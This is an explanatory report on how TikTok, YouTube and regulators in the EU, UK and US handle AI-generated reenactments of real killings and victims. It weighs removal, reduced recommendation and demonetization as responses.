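TikTok says its software checks every video before it appears, removes clear violations, and sends doubtful ones to human moderators. Videos that attract many views may go back to moderators for another look. In 2024, more than 96% of the videos that the software removed came down before anyone had seen them.

That percentage leaves out the videos the software missed. If the software removed 100 reenactments before anyone saw them and overlooked 10,000, TikTok could still report a success rate of 100%. To estimate how many it missed, TikTok would need to draw a random sample of videos that stayed up and report how many broke the rules.

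The methods that work best on other illegal material are also less effective against AI-generated reenactments. To find images of child sexual abuse, TikTok compares uploads with lists of digital fingerprints of known files. A newly generated reenactment has no fingerprint on any list, and the next user can generate a different video. Software that detects similar videos can catch edited copies of a clip, but probably not a new scene with the same attacker.

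TikTok (2025) reported removing 17 networks with more than 920 accounts that spread hate, some of which celebrated terrorist attacks. Such removals are better suited to organised extremists than to a teenager who posts romances about killers. TikTok also plans to detect accounts that post AI spam, which should catch people who publish clips in bulk. Southern (2026), in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*, reported in July that the test of this detection would cover politics, financial advice and medicine. The list did not include violent crime, but the October account by 黃 adds current affairs, which might include a recent attack.

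Platforms respond unevenly to outside reports. TikTok deleted fewer than half of the videos of dead people that Mantzarlis sent it, and YouTube removed none. YouTube usually gives first offenders a warning, which can expire 90 days after they take a short training course. It can terminate a channel after three strikes within 90 days. The threat of losing a channel may deter someone with a large following, but it does little to deter someone who opens a new account for each format.

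Public records don't show how many reenactments platforms remove. European law requires large platforms to file a reason for each removal in a public database. In one entry, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), TikTok reports removing an item for harassment and bullying after someone complained. Beyond the complaint, the entry gives only a general description of the rule, so a researcher couldn't tell from such an entry whether the item was an insult or a video animating a murdered child's face.

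California tried to make companies report on moderation by type of content. In September 2024 a federal appeals court found those requirements unconstitutional, and TikTok cites that decision as its reason for omitting the figures from its report.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on notices of illegal content, explain their decisions and let users appeal. It leaves the definition of illegal content to other European and national laws. Germany's criminal code, for instance, bans depictions that glorify or trivialise cruel violence against people, but this may not cover a video of a killer dancing alone, which shows no violence.

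The act's rules for the largest platforms are more relevant. These platforms must assess the risks their services, including their recommendation systems, create for children and for people's mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A regulator could therefore ask TikTok what it does about reenactments without first proving that any single clip is illegal. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Vetted researchers can request data from them, so they don't have to rely on the uninformative public database.

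The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, as Gao and colleagues explain. Lawmakers scheduled these duties to begin in August 2026, although the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to give existing generators more time. People who publish deepfakes must also disclose them, but the act exempts personal, non-professional use and defines a deepfake as something that would falsely appear authentic. A fan's clip of a dancing killer would not need disclosure, because it is personal and would not appear authentic. China's labelling rules are broader and apply to all kinds of AI content.

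Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to remove illegal content when they learn of it, and to protect children from material that encourages serious violence or depicts it realistically. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The child-protection duty covers a realistic restaging of a massacre. It covers a comic or romantic clip only if a regulator accepts that the clip encourages violence, which is hard to show for a single video.

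American law mostly lets companies decide whether to remove reenactments. Section 230 protects platforms that leave up what users post, as well as those that remove it in good faith. The First Amendment limits what the government can order them to take down, and most reenactments are probably lawful speech. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers only intimate images.

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 also protects a platform's recommendations. In August 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a claim against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old girl who attempted a choking challenge that had appeared in her feed. It held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. In February 2025 another appeals court rejected a claim against Meta by a woman whose father was killed in the Charleston church attack. She had argued that Facebook's ranking helped to radicalise the killer. The outcome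 of a family's lawsuit over a recommended reenactment might therefore depend on where the family filed it.

### Removing the clip, its reach or its payment

Refusing payment restricts free expression the least, because the video stays up. YouTube can already switch off earnings on all of a person's accounts when one of them breaks its extremism policy, even if YouTube issues only a warning. Media Matters argued that TikTok's payment scheme appeared to reward disturbing true-crime clips and that the company should make sure it doesn't. A platform could refuse to pay for any AI video that shows a real killer or murder victim. Newsrooms would lose little, but an independent documentary maker who relied on the income would have good reason to object.

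The measure would work only on people who want money, and most fans earn nothing from their clips. It would also have to cover shop commissions and links to paid courses, or sellers would keep using reenactments to attract customers.

Limiting a video's reach addresses more of the harm. TikTok keeps some categories of video available but excludes them from the For You feed. Before September, these included graphic fictional violence, posts by anyone under 16, and realistic videos that TikTok had not yet confirmed as AI-generated and that might harm private people. Users can appeal this restriction. Experiments with reordered feeds suggest that platforms could stop recommending some harmful material with little loss of engagement.

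This approach would make people much less likely to come across a clip of a dancing killer by accident, while researchers and a satirist's followers could still find it. Committed fans could also find it, as they did on Tumblr before any feed recommended such material. According to 黃, TikTok was testing a setting that lets users choose how much AI content they see, and *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company announced further controls in November. Such settings help people who already know what they want to avoid, but they do nothing about a teenager who wants to see more of this material.

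Removal does the most harm when a platform gets it wrong. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes how TikTok removed a British fact-checker's video on avoiding false claims about war in the Middle East. The company cited its ban on threats and glorifying violence, then rejected an appeal, although the rule had a written exception for educational videos. One case can't show how often this happens.

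In moderation, speed matters as much as accuracy. Suppose a clip gets 500,000 views on its first day and its daily views halve after that, for a total of about a million. Removing it after three days would prevent only an eighth of the views. A platform could prevent far more by keeping AI videos of recent attacks out of recommendations until a moderator had reviewed them. This would also delay legitimate AI-assisted news reconstructions in the hours when people most want them, so verified newsrooms would need faster review.

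When platforms delete clips, researchers also lose access to them. Platforms could keep private copies for vetted researchers and for investigators who need to know what an attacker watched. Without such copies, stricter removal would make it harder to find out whether these clips influence anyone.

Of the three measures, however, only removal addresses a bereaved family's complaint. Demonetizing a video does almost nothing for a mother whose dead child appears in it. Recommending it less would make her less likely to come across it by chance, but strangers could still send her the link. The case for quick removal is therefore strongest for realistic simulations of victims that the family has not approved. In those cases, a moderator can ask the relatives instead of guessing what the maker meant.
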